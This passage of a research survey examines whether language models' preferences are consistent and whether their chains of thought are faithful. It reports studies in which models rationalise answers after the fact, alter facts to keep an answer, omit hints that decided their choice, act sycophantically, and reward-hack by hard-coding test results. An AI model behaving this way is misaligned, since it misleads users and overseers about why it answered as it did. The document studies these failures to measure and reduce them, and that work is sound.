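Buchanan and Foster found that models can rank options consistently without writing anything first. They gave twelve non-thinking models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models had to choose between the two with a single token, A or B. When their answers to two pairs implied an answer to a third, four models always gave the implied answer, seven gave it in 95.7–99.4% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku gave it in 85.7%.

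This study treats the order of the options differently from *Sparks of Rationality*, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Tak and colleagues counted a choice that changed with the order as a violation of completeness. Buchanan and Foster asked about each pair in both orders and subtracted the effect of position before testing transitivity. That effect was large. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models put, on average, more than 95% of the probability on one of the two labels. Someone who asks in only one order still gets an answer affected by position, which could determine the choice when the options are closely matched.

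The portfolio task is also unusually easy to be coherent about. If a model gives each portfolio a fixed score and picks the higher one, its choices are automatically transitive. Buchanan and Foster fitted the score

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures how strongly the model avoids risk. For the open models, this simple formula accounted for 89–98% of the variation in how strongly they preferred one portfolio to the other. All twelve models avoided risk, but β varied almost fourfold, so two coherent models can recommend different portfolios from the same menu.

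Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others should not affect the choice between those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the independence axiom above. No model fully passed this test. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest score, which corresponds to a roughly 15-fold change in the odds between the two original portfolios. Adding the third portfolio changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two more than it changed which one they preferred.

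### When the options are moral violations

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. The seven principles form 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of situations, from severe to mild, and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model and 60 sets across the five models. They ran all the models with reasoning off and read the probability of each answer from the first token.

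Since the answers are probabilities, a test of transitivity has to specify how much error to allow. Wasson and colleagues used three standards:

| Standard | What it requires | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | One ranking exists such that, for every pair, the model favours the higher-ranked violation with probability of at least 1/2 | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty | The same, with probability of at least 9/10 | 8 of 60 |
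| Mixture | The probabilities could come from a model that draws one of several rankings at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

If a model's preference on each of the 21 pairs were a coin flip, it would pass the weak standard about once in 416 tries, because only 7! = 5,040 of the 2²¹ possible patterns fit a ranking. The models passed far more often than that, so their choices had real structure. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the weak standard on 10 of its 12 sets and the strict one on 6. DeepSeek V3.2 passed the weak standard on 9 sets and the strict one on none, so its choices usually fit a ranking, but only loosely.

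The ranking often depended on which situation the prompt listed first. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the order changed the ranking or changed where transitivity failed. In one of Grok's sets, the swap nearly reversed the ranking. If the prompts list the principles in a fixed sequence, a bias towards the first-listed situation could create a ranking by itself.

Averaging hid all of this. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, four of the five models passed both the weak and the mixture standards. They also had nearly identical rankings, with harm to people's bodies as the worst violation and disloyalty as the mildest. Yet none of the models' individual sets of choices matched these average rankings, so reporting only the averages would have wrongly suggested that the models applied a shared moral hierarchy.

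Combining answers can also make them incoherent. Suppose a model draws one of three rankings at random on each run: ABC, BCA or CAB. The answers within each run are coherent. But A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so a majority vote on each pair tends to produce a cycle, even though voting makes the answer to each question steadier.

Wasson and colleagues leave open whether written steps would help. Buchanan and Foster's results show that steps aren't necessary when the options are easy to score. Steps might help more with moral choices, where the model first has to pick a standard, but only if it picks the same one each time.

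### Reversed questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested whether models' answers to factual questions are consistent with each other. They asked questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y bigger than X?", using pairs for which exactly one answer should be yes. The 4,834 pairs covered properties such as film release dates and the locations of places. Fifteen models and one pretrained baseline answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step.

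One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. Over 200 runs of each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

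A single contradiction like this could be chance, so the researchers counted a pair only if it met three criteria:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. For example, it was right ten times out of ten on one and at most five times on the other.
- Across all questions of the same type, such as which of two books is shorter, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 percentage points.
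- The question it did worse on was the one where the correct answer went against that lean.

The first criterion screens out random variation. The other two select errors that fit a general tendency to answer yes or to answer no. The resulting rates therefore cover only one systematic kind of contradiction and can leave out occasional ones.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%, followed by Claude Haiku 3.5 with 7.42%. DeepSeek R1 had 0.37%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 with thinking had 0.04%, or two pairs, against 1.84% without thinking. This is good evidence that reasoning models contradict themselves less on such questions, although the models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models did not always do better, since the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 had a lower rate (0.45%) than Sonnet 3.7 without thinking.

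Sonnet 3.7's score was near-perfect partly because it declined to answer some questions. With a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, at least one of its ten responses lacked a clear yes or no on 27% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 6.5%, and the rate of contradictory pairs rose slightly. On some questions where responses with the smaller budget cited a lack of information, responses with the larger budget contained made-up reasons for an answer.

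Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2–19.6%, because they included more ambiguous questions. If two places can each reasonably count as "not south of" the other, answering no to both questions isn't a contradiction. The researchers inspected samples by hand over five rounds and tightened their filter each time, which brought the range down to 0.04–13.5%. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs, or around 97, are still ambiguous. That is too few to explain GPT-4o-mini's result, but ambiguity could in principle account for all 18 or so of DeepSeek R1's contradictions.

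### Altered facts or switched arguments

The contradictory traces mostly followed two patterns. In one, the model *altered the facts*, for instance giving a film one release date for the first question and a different one for the reversed question. In the other, it *switched arguments*, as Gemini did with the river. For the typical model, 52% of the contradictory pairs showed only altered facts, 18% showed only switched arguments, and most of the rest showed both.

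Arcuschin and colleagues think that models often lean towards an answer first and then write reasons for it. A rival explanation is uneven recall. Different wordings may bring different facts to the surface, and the model may then reason honestly from whatever it recalled. The researchers offer three arguments against this:

- Where a model kept the facts and switched only the argument, a difference in recall cannot be the cause.
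- Where the facts did change, they tended to be right for one question and wrong for the reverse, in the direction that preserved the answer.
- Measurements of the models' internal activations could partly predict the lean before the model had written any reasoning.

The first argument is strong but covers only 18% of the pairs. The second is weaker, because the criteria already selected pairs where the model got one question right and the other wrong in the direction of its lean. The third shows that a lean exists early, but not that it causes the changed facts. Uneven recall could still explain the pairs that show only altered facts, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established the direction of causality. Under either explanation, people who rely on the answers get the same contradiction.

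### Steps that a model itself rejects

A model can also contradict itself about what counts as a valid argument. In a second experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students. They kept only the solutions with correct final answers and identified the steps each argument depended on. They then used a model to flag steps that were clearly illogical but presented as sound, and checked the flagged cases by hand.

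One problem was to find the positive integers n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 without thinking correctly answered that only n = 1 works. It ruled out every larger n by trying a single set of numbers with n = 2, which failed, and then writing that a "careful examination of the constraints" had left no solutions. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid.

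When the researchers generated new solutions to problems where they had confirmed a shortcut, 65% contained one again, against a baseline of 18.8%, so these weren't isolated slips. Memorised answers don't seem to fully explain the shortcuts, because they also appeared on the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended. Thinking models took fewer shortcuts than their non-thinking counterparts at all three developers, but Arcuschin and colleagues expect the problem to continue as long as training rewards only the final answer.

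### Training models to agree with themselves

Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it never directly penalises a contradiction between two answers. Pres and colleagues, whose consistency test φ gives 0 for a pass and −1 for a violation, propose adding that test to the training objective:

maximise L(θ) + λ · E[φ].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L rewards good individual answers, E[φ] is the average result of the consistency test over related questions, and λ sets how much consistency counts. They argue that this is practical because checking whether two answers agree is often easier than writing a correct one, and a language model can do much of the checking.

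A developer could turn each test in this section into such a penalty. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest penalising a model that gives the same answer to a question and its reverse. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes penalising violations of rationality axioms. A developer could generate betting or budgeting problems, ask the model to choose, and check whether its choices are consistent with one another. Andrews points out that this needs no human feedback or answer key.

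The lack of an answer key is also the penalty's weakness. If a model misinterprets the benefit rule in the same way for everyone, the penalty does not correct the error, and it can even reinforce an existing fault. Pres and colleagues would keep the ordinary objective L alongside the penalty to stop models from giving useless but consistent answers. They also accept that the penalty could make models too rigid where context should matter.

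Africa and Mani (2026) tested this danger in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* by applying seven training methods to open models that they had deliberately taught to misbehave. Some models were *sycophantic*, so they agreed when a user said that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 was 8, although it is 6. Others had learned *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by hard-coding the expected test results.

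One method trained a model to process a prompt with a misleading cue the same way as the prompt without the cue. On average, this lowered reward hacking by 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19. Most of the other methods also raised sycophancy. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training strengthens whatever behaviour is already stable. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms that didn't persist under consistency training.

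In a control experiment, the researchers retrained each model on one of its own answers per prompt, without selecting for consistency. Reward hacking still tended to fall, and sycophancy didn't rise. Much of the drop in reward hacking therefore seems to come from the retraining itself, and the rise in sycophancy from selecting for consistency.

The harm also depended on whether the model had already been through instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 models without instruction tuning, but lowered it by an average of 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani recommend removing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again afterwards.

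## Do the written steps show what decided the answer?

Answers that are repeatable and consistent with each other can still depend on something that doesn't appear in the traces. In the benefit example, the model wrote a correct derivation for Ruth, but its answer flipped when someone deleted the caseworker's note, "looks eligible to me". A model that followed such notes every time could pass a repeatability test. Since rereading a trace doesn't reveal this influence, researchers have to change something in the prompt or the trace and see whether the answer changes.

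### Four requirements for faithfulness

Barez and colleagues list four requirements for a faithful trace:

- **Causal relevance:** each step makes a difference. If someone can replace a step with its negation and the model still gives the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer comes from the steps, and not from something else that the steps merely accompany.
- **Completeness:** the trace discloses every critical cause of the answer, though it need not describe every internal computation.
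- **Soundness:** the reasoning meets the standards of correct reasoning for the task, such as logic or the law.

Their example is a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, so its perimeter is 30 cm. Suppose the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model might work out the third side correctly, copy 32 into its last step, and never mention the false line. The answer then doesn't depend on the written steps, and those steps are incomplete.

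Soundness compares the reasoning with an outside standard, while the other three requirements compare the trace with the computation behind the answer. The model that granted Omar the benefit despite his high income had misread the rule. An accurate trace of that reasoning would be unsound, and a trace that gave a sound argument instead would misreport what the model did. If faithfulness requires all four, a model that reasons badly can never produce a faithful trace, even when the trace is accurate.

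Barez and colleagues write that soundness is "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but soon afterwards they call all four requirements, including soundness, jointly necessary. It seems better to drop soundness from the list and assess it separately, as normative correctness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) does this. It calls a trace faithful if the trace reflects the information the model relied on, and treats the validity of the reasoning as a separate question.

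### How many papers rely on traces as explanations

Barez and colleagues also tried to measure how often researchers assume that chains of thought are faithful. They collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and used GPT-4o to classify each one from excerpts. GPT-4o classified 217 papers (21.7%) as containing a method, measurement or safety argument that would fail if traces did not reflect the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35) and autonomous systems (14 of 37), and similar to the overall share in law and finance (3 of 13).

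The overall figure is probably too high. A human annotator who classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels rejected 10 that GPT-4o had counted. If GPT-4o counted about 22 of those 100, matching its overall rate, the annotator rejected nearly half of them. Most of the disputed papers used traces inside a method, for instance as a training signal, without claiming that the traces explain anything. The figures for the three high-stakes fields are more reliable because the researchers checked them by hand, but they cover only 85 papers.

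### Hidden cues

The simplest test of completeness is to add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the trace mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by rearranging the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and when it pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models never mentioned the pattern in their traces and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

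Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added a hint that stated an answer. If a model picks that answer with the hint but a different one without it, the hint decided the answer, and a complete trace should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

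These rates cover only the cases where there was a hint to report. Claude's traces left out the hint in about 75% of those cases, which doesn't mean that 75% of all its traces were unfaithful. If the same rate held for caseworkers' notes, then for every 100 decisions that a note changed, about 75 traces would give no sign of the note's influence.

The rate also depends on the cue and the model. In a separate study by Chua and Evans, cited by Barez and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cues 59% of the time and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 only 7%. Training a model to reason therefore seems to make it more likely to mention such influences, though it still often omits them. Model size seems to matter less. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) cites a comparison of twelve open reasoning models in which training method and model family predicted acknowledgement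 better than the number of parameters did.

A low rate of acknowledgement is good evidence that traces leave things out, although researchers dispute whether leaving out a hint always makes a trace unfaithful. A high rate is much weaker evidence that traces are complete, because a model might report the planted hint and omit another influence that nobody tested. The test also works only if the model uses the hint. According to the LessWrong post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, Anthropic's system cards have said that such tests no longer work because newer models don't use the hints, a claim the post disputes in its title.

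Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a model's internal activations as it worked on a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a derivation, including an intermediate value of 0.8 that led to 4. Their analysis showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen 0.8 because it would give 4. This is stronger evidence than a missing acknowledgement, but it comes from a single example.

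### Cutting and editing the trace

Hidden cues test whether something outside the trace affected the answer. To test whether the trace itself did, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the traces of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The traces were short, with an average of four sentences. The two main tests were:

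- **Truncation.** The researchers cut the trace after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences didn't decide it.
- **Inserted mistakes.** They replaced one sentence with a version that contained an error, let the model write the rest of the trace, and asked for the answer.

In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace but not in the prompt, the model used the altered figure to calculate 6%, which wasn't an option, and picked 4.67% instead.

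The table shows how often the edits changed the answer, averaged over the places where the researchers could make them. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Task | Truncation | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy without → with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| Mixed exam subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
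| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% → 63% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% → 84% |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% → 90% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

The model's answers depended on its written steps mostly when it did badly without them. On the easier science questions, its answer was usually fixed before it wrote anything. Steps can also affect answers without improving them much. On the logic questions, editing the steps often changed the answer, but writing steps raised accuracy by only one point.

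Lanham and colleagues also checked whether the steps helped through something other than their visible content. They had a language model reword the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, and accuracy barely changed, so the useful information wasn't hidden in the exact phrasing. When they replaced the trace with rows of dots, accuracy was no higher than with a direct answer, as Wei and colleagues had found earlier.

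Larger models relied less on their written steps. On seven of the eight tasks, writing steps changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, reliance fell as the models grew and as the sums got easier. An office that upgrades to a more capable model might therefore get better decisions, but the written steps would have less influence on them.

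These tests can show that a model ignores its trace but not that a trace is faithful, because the researchers had no independent record of the model's internal process to compare it with. Truncation can also make a trace look less useful than it is. If the trace stops just before the last multiplication, the model may use the earlier steps, do that multiplication internally, and still reach the same answer.

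### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, ran a similar test on ten much newer models. They asked each model to think step by step, split its response into sentences, and measured three things:

- **Necessity:** how often the answer changes when they remove one step and keep the rest.
- **Sufficiency:** how often the model gives its original answer when it sees only one step.
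- **Order sensitivity:** how often the answer changes when they shuffle the steps.

They call reasoning "decorative" when necessity is at most 30% and sufficiency is above 50%. The table gives necessity followed by sufficiency, as percentages, for the six models with results on at least three tasks.

| Model | Sentiment of film reviews | Grade-school mathematics | News topics | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
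| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8 / 91.4 | 4.8 / 88.7 | 3.5 / 69.9 | 1.7 / 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 8.8 / 80.3 | 14.2 / 61.5 | 0.1 / 95.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 / 96.7 | 3.6 / 93.4 | 2.4 / 55.7 | 4.0 / 78.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3 / 98.9 | 10.9 / 88.9 | 1.0 / 53.1 | 1.2 / 92.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 / 79.5 | 1.4 / 90.9 | 38.6 / 41.1 | – |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 / 60.7 | 28.4 / 70.5 | 76.2 / 23.8 | – |

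Shuffling also made little difference to most models. It changed GPT-5.4's answer in 0.1% of sentiment trials and 2.5% of mathematics trials. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models decide on an answer first and then write explanations that describe "reasoning the model did not perform".

A necessity score of 0% doesn't show that the model ignored its steps, because the steps that remain after one is removed often still contain the answer. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. Claude wrote two steps: 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, and 9 × $2 = $18. Without the first step, the second still includes $18. Without the second, only one multiplication is left. Necessity for this trace was 0%, but it would probably be 0% even for a model that had used both steps. The researchers removed each step only after the model had written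 the later ones, which already contained the removed step's result. Lanham and colleagues avoided this problem in their test with inserted mistakes by letting the model rewrite everything after the mistake.

Sufficiency may also be high because the models could answer the questions without any steps. On the medical exam, the answers are option letters, which a model could hardly work out from a single step unless it also saw the question. The study did not test the models on the question alone, so it cannot separate what a step contributed from what the model could do anyway. The tasks were also easy for these models. Claude, for example, got 93% of the sentiment questions, 96% of the mathematics problems and 93% of the medical questions right.

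Basu and Chakraborty consider whether models might have several valid routes to the same answer. They reply that a model which needs only one step, in any order, is probably reacting to single cues. But a single cue is sometimes enough. If an applicant for the benefit is 40, not disabled and has an income of 45,000, his age and his income each justify a refusal. A model could weigh both properly and still refuse him when either is missing from the trace. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates of decorative reasoning may be upper bounds.

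The apparent exceptions are doubtful as well. MiniMax changed its answer on sentiment in 37.1% of cases when a step was missing, which Basu and Chakraborty treat as genuine reasoning. But it also changed its answer in 38.1% of cases when the steps were only reordered, and order should hardly matter for judging a film review. Its answers may simply have been unstable. Basu and Chakraborty ran the models at temperature zero, but ReasonBENCH found that this doesn't guarantee the same answer twice, and they didn't measure how often the answer changed when the trace was left unedited. Nemotron-Ultra had the highest necessity on mathematics, 88.7%, but got only 43% of the problems right.

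The study also wrongly states that none of the ten models has open weights, the parameter files that let anyone run and inspect a model. At least two of them do, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Researchers could therefore inspect some of these models directly, but Basu and Chakraborty examined the internals of only two small Qwen3 models.

The results do show that a reader can't infer a step's importance from its place in a tidy argument. In these tests, removing an observation that the written steps used to support a diagnosis, such as a raised count of certain white blood cells, almost never changed the diagnosis. A doctor reading those steps might assume that the model would have hesitated without the observation.

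Other studies also find that traces mix steps that matter with steps that don't. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimated the effect of individual steps on mathematics problems and found that a small subset influenced the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes how to find when a reasoning model settles on its answer by cutting the trace after each sentence, inserting the marker that ends the thinking phase, and making the model answer at once. Using internal measurements, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine open-weight models often kept writing out reasoning after they had settled on an answer. Even if the text after that point doesn't affect the answer, the text before it still could.

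### How much each step changes the odds

Removing or rewriting a step creates text that the model might never have produced, and Barez and colleagues warn that this alone may make the model behave unpredictably. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* avoids this problem by leaving the trace unchanged. The researchers stop at some point in the trace and have the model continue from there many times. They then add the next step of the original trace and have the model continue many times from the new point.

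Let s be the prompt and all the steps so far, and let a be the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer when it continues from s. Q(s,a) is the same probability once step a is in place. The *advantage* of the step is the difference:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

In the model's solution to a competition geometry problem, two sentences look equally important but had different effects on the probability of the final answer. The first was a check for an error in the problem setup, and it didn't change the probability at all. The second, a check on the position of point A, uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

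The team used small Qwen3 models, mostly with thinking off, on problems from six mathematics benchmarks. They ran 50 continuations at every step and called a step *consequential* if it lastingly changed the probability by more than 0.1. Such steps were rare, making up about 2% of all steps in the 1.7-billion-parameter model without thinking. In this model's correct solutions, steps where it checked its work or dealt with uncertainty were the most likely to be consequential, although it wrote fewer of them than with thinking on. In its incorrect solutions, steps that stated the final answer were the most likely to be consequential, which suggests that the model often made up a wrong answer at the end.

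Consequential steps were more common on hard problems. Nearly every response to the hardest competition problems contained at least one, while responses to grade-school problems often contained none. The definition helps explain this. Each step starts from the state the previous one ended in, so the advantages along a trace add up to the final probability minus the initial one. If the model would give its answer 98% of the time before writing anything, the steps can add a net total of only 0.02, whereas if it would do so 10% of the time, they have to add 0.9.

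However, a low advantage shows only that a step did little to change the model's expected result. The step may still be necessary. V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over all the steps the model might write next. If the model is certain to write "18,500 is below 20,000" next in Ruth's case, then Q(s,a) equals V(s) and the advantage is zero, even if the verdict depends entirely on that sentence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* makes the same point with a logical formula that a strong model always solves correctly.

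The researchers also gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, 100 anecdotes about people whom most readers judged to be in the wrong, with and without a cue suggesting that the person was not in the wrong. The model said the person was not in the wrong 37% of the time without the cue and 95% of the time with it. The share of responses with a consequential step fell from 58% to 15% when the cue was added. With the cue, the verdict was usually settled before the model wrote anything, so even a step that openly mentioned the cue might not affect it.

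### Can a reader spot the steps that matter?

Measuring advantage takes about 15,000 continuations for a trace of 300 steps. Picking out the important steps by reading would take much less computation, if it worked. The same researchers asked four Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters to rate the advantage of every step. They scored the ratings on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 1 and random guessing gets about 0.02. Because the measured advantages are noisy, they estimated that the highest realistic score was roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

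The judges did better than chance, but even the best one scored only about a ninth of that ceiling on problems from the main test set. Training models for the task helped, mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where the trained models scored 0.28–0.30, about half the ceiling. They scored only 0.065–0.10 on correct solutions. The gap may partly reflect a shortcut, because flagging the step that states the final answer is often enough in a wrong solution.

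This is fairly strong evidence that the wording of a step is a poor guide to its influence, at least in correct solutions to mathematics problems by small models. Larger trained judges were hardly better than small ones, so lack of ability is probably not the main problem. The study didn't test human readers, and a stronger judge might do better. But an auditor who marks one sentence in a trace as decisive is making the same kind of guess, usually without measurements to check it against.

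### When the model needs its steps

The main objection to this evidence is that it comes mostly from tasks where the model didn't need to write steps. If a problem takes more serial computation than the model can do internally, the model has to do some of it in the written steps. Those steps are then part of the computation, so changing them should change the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that this can happen and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task.

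Xin tested the argument on a task where every correct step is known. Four letters sit in four boxes, and the model has to say where they end up after a series of swaps. It writes the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the model relies on the written arrangements, it will apply the remaining swaps to the wrong one and reach a predictable wrong answer.

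Without written steps, no model could handle four or more swaps. The capable ones averaged 4.1% accuracy, about the same as the 4.2% expected from guessing among the 24 possible arrangements. With steps, the smallest Qwen3 models (0.6 billion parameters) followed the altered arrangement 16–18% of the time, and the largest (14 billion) did so 97–100% of the time. The models almost never returned to the correct sequence.

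Part of this increase arises because a model that can't track swaps can't follow an edit either. But larger models still relied on their steps more when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. This seems to contradict Lanham and colleagues, who found that larger models rely on their steps less. Xin's explanation is that larger models could often solve Lanham and colleagues' tasks internally, while no model tested could solve the box task that way.

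Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern on ordinary benchmarks. They took a model's correct answers, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. Asking for the answer in a new turn, by contrast, gives the model a chance to work it out again from the question. The table shows how often the model ended with a wrong answer, with its normal accuracy on the benchmark in brackets.

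| Model | Grade-school mathematics | Mixed exam subjects | Hard reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed inserted errors more often on benchmarks where they were less accurate. The reasoning-trained DeepSeek model fits this pattern less well. It got most of the grade-school problems wrong in normal use, but rarely followed an inserted error on those it could solve, perhaps because it had been trained to check its work.

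The size of the effect is uncertain. When human annotators checked a random sample of Gemma's responses, errors carried through in 24% of the BBH cases, compared with 44% under the study's own labels. The 24% figure was still higher than those for exam subjects (15%) and grade-school mathematics (0%). Some of the inserted errors were just confident statements of a wrong answer. A model that follows such a statement on a hard question may just be suggestible, so this doesn't show that it relies on the steps it writes itself. The cleanest comparison uses only altered numbers and operators, which led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school problems and 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic.

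Training may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, found that fine-tuning and training on human feedback weakened the link from the reasoning to the answer, while examples in the prompt strengthened it. Xin found almost no difference between Qwen3 models before and after such training, once they were large enough to do the task. Models may have no way to solve the box task without the written steps, so training could do little to weaken the link.

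These results support the argument from necessity for causal dependence, one of the four requirements. When a small model can't solve a problem without steps, its answer usually depends on them. Neither study tested models above 14 billion parameters, and Xin ran the Qwen3 models with thinking turned off, so the results may not apply to the long traces of current reasoning models.

Even when a model needs its written steps to reach an answer, those steps may not include everything that influenced it. Suppose the benefit rule made each month's entitlement depend on the month before, and a model had to write out 24 months to reach a verdict. The caseworker's note could still influence how the model read an ambiguous payslip in month 7 without appearing in any of the steps.

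The argument from necessity also covers fewer tasks as models improve. Without written steps, the accuracy of Qwen3 models on problems with only two swaps rose from 9% to 58% as model size increased, so Xin expects reliance on short traces to fall eventually. The argument already fails to cover Ruth's case, since a capable model can probably apply her rule without writing anything. If the model gives the same verdicts when asked for the answer alone, the argument gives an office no reason to believe that the written steps decided them.

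## How far can a faithfulness score be trusted?

Chen and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 39% of the time. On comparable questions, Young (2026) obtained figures of 74.8% and 94.8% in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. The two studies used different prompts and model versions, so the 39% isn't directly comparable with Young's figures. But Young's two figures come from the same traces, so the 20-point gap between them depends only on what counts as acknowledging a hint.

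### What counts as acknowledging a hint

Young used 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each hint pointed to a particular wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer, and Young labelled all of these traces in three ways:

- **Keyword search.** A program looks for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". Any match counts as faithful.
- **Keyword search plus a panel.** Where no pattern matches, three language models vote on whether the trace acknowledges the hint.
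- **A single judge.** Claude Sonnet 4 decides whether the trace treats the hint as a reason for the answer. A passing mention is not enough.

The overall rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. The table compares the panel method with the Claude judge for each type of hint.

| Hint | Search plus panel | Claude judge | Same label | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
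| The model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| Metadata attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| What the grading system expects | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 |
| Unethical information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 |

Cohen's κ corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two methods assigned labels independently at their own rates. For the expert hints, pₑ is 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461 ≈ 0.54. The observed agreement was 0.565, so the two methods agreed hardly more often than chance.

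In nearly all the disagreements on expert hints, only the panel method counted the trace as faithful (883 cases, compared with 2 where only Claude did). In a typical example, the trace notes that a professor suggested B and then says that a careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The keyword search picks up the mention of the professor. Claude takes the analysis to be the stated reason and marks the trace unfaithful.

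Young considers both readings defensible. But he included these cases only because the model had given a different answer without the hint. If the hint caused the switch, the claim to have reached B independently is misleading, and the stricter label seems closer to the usual meaning of faithfulness. The looser label is still useful to an auditor, who can at least learn what to check when a trace mentions the professor.

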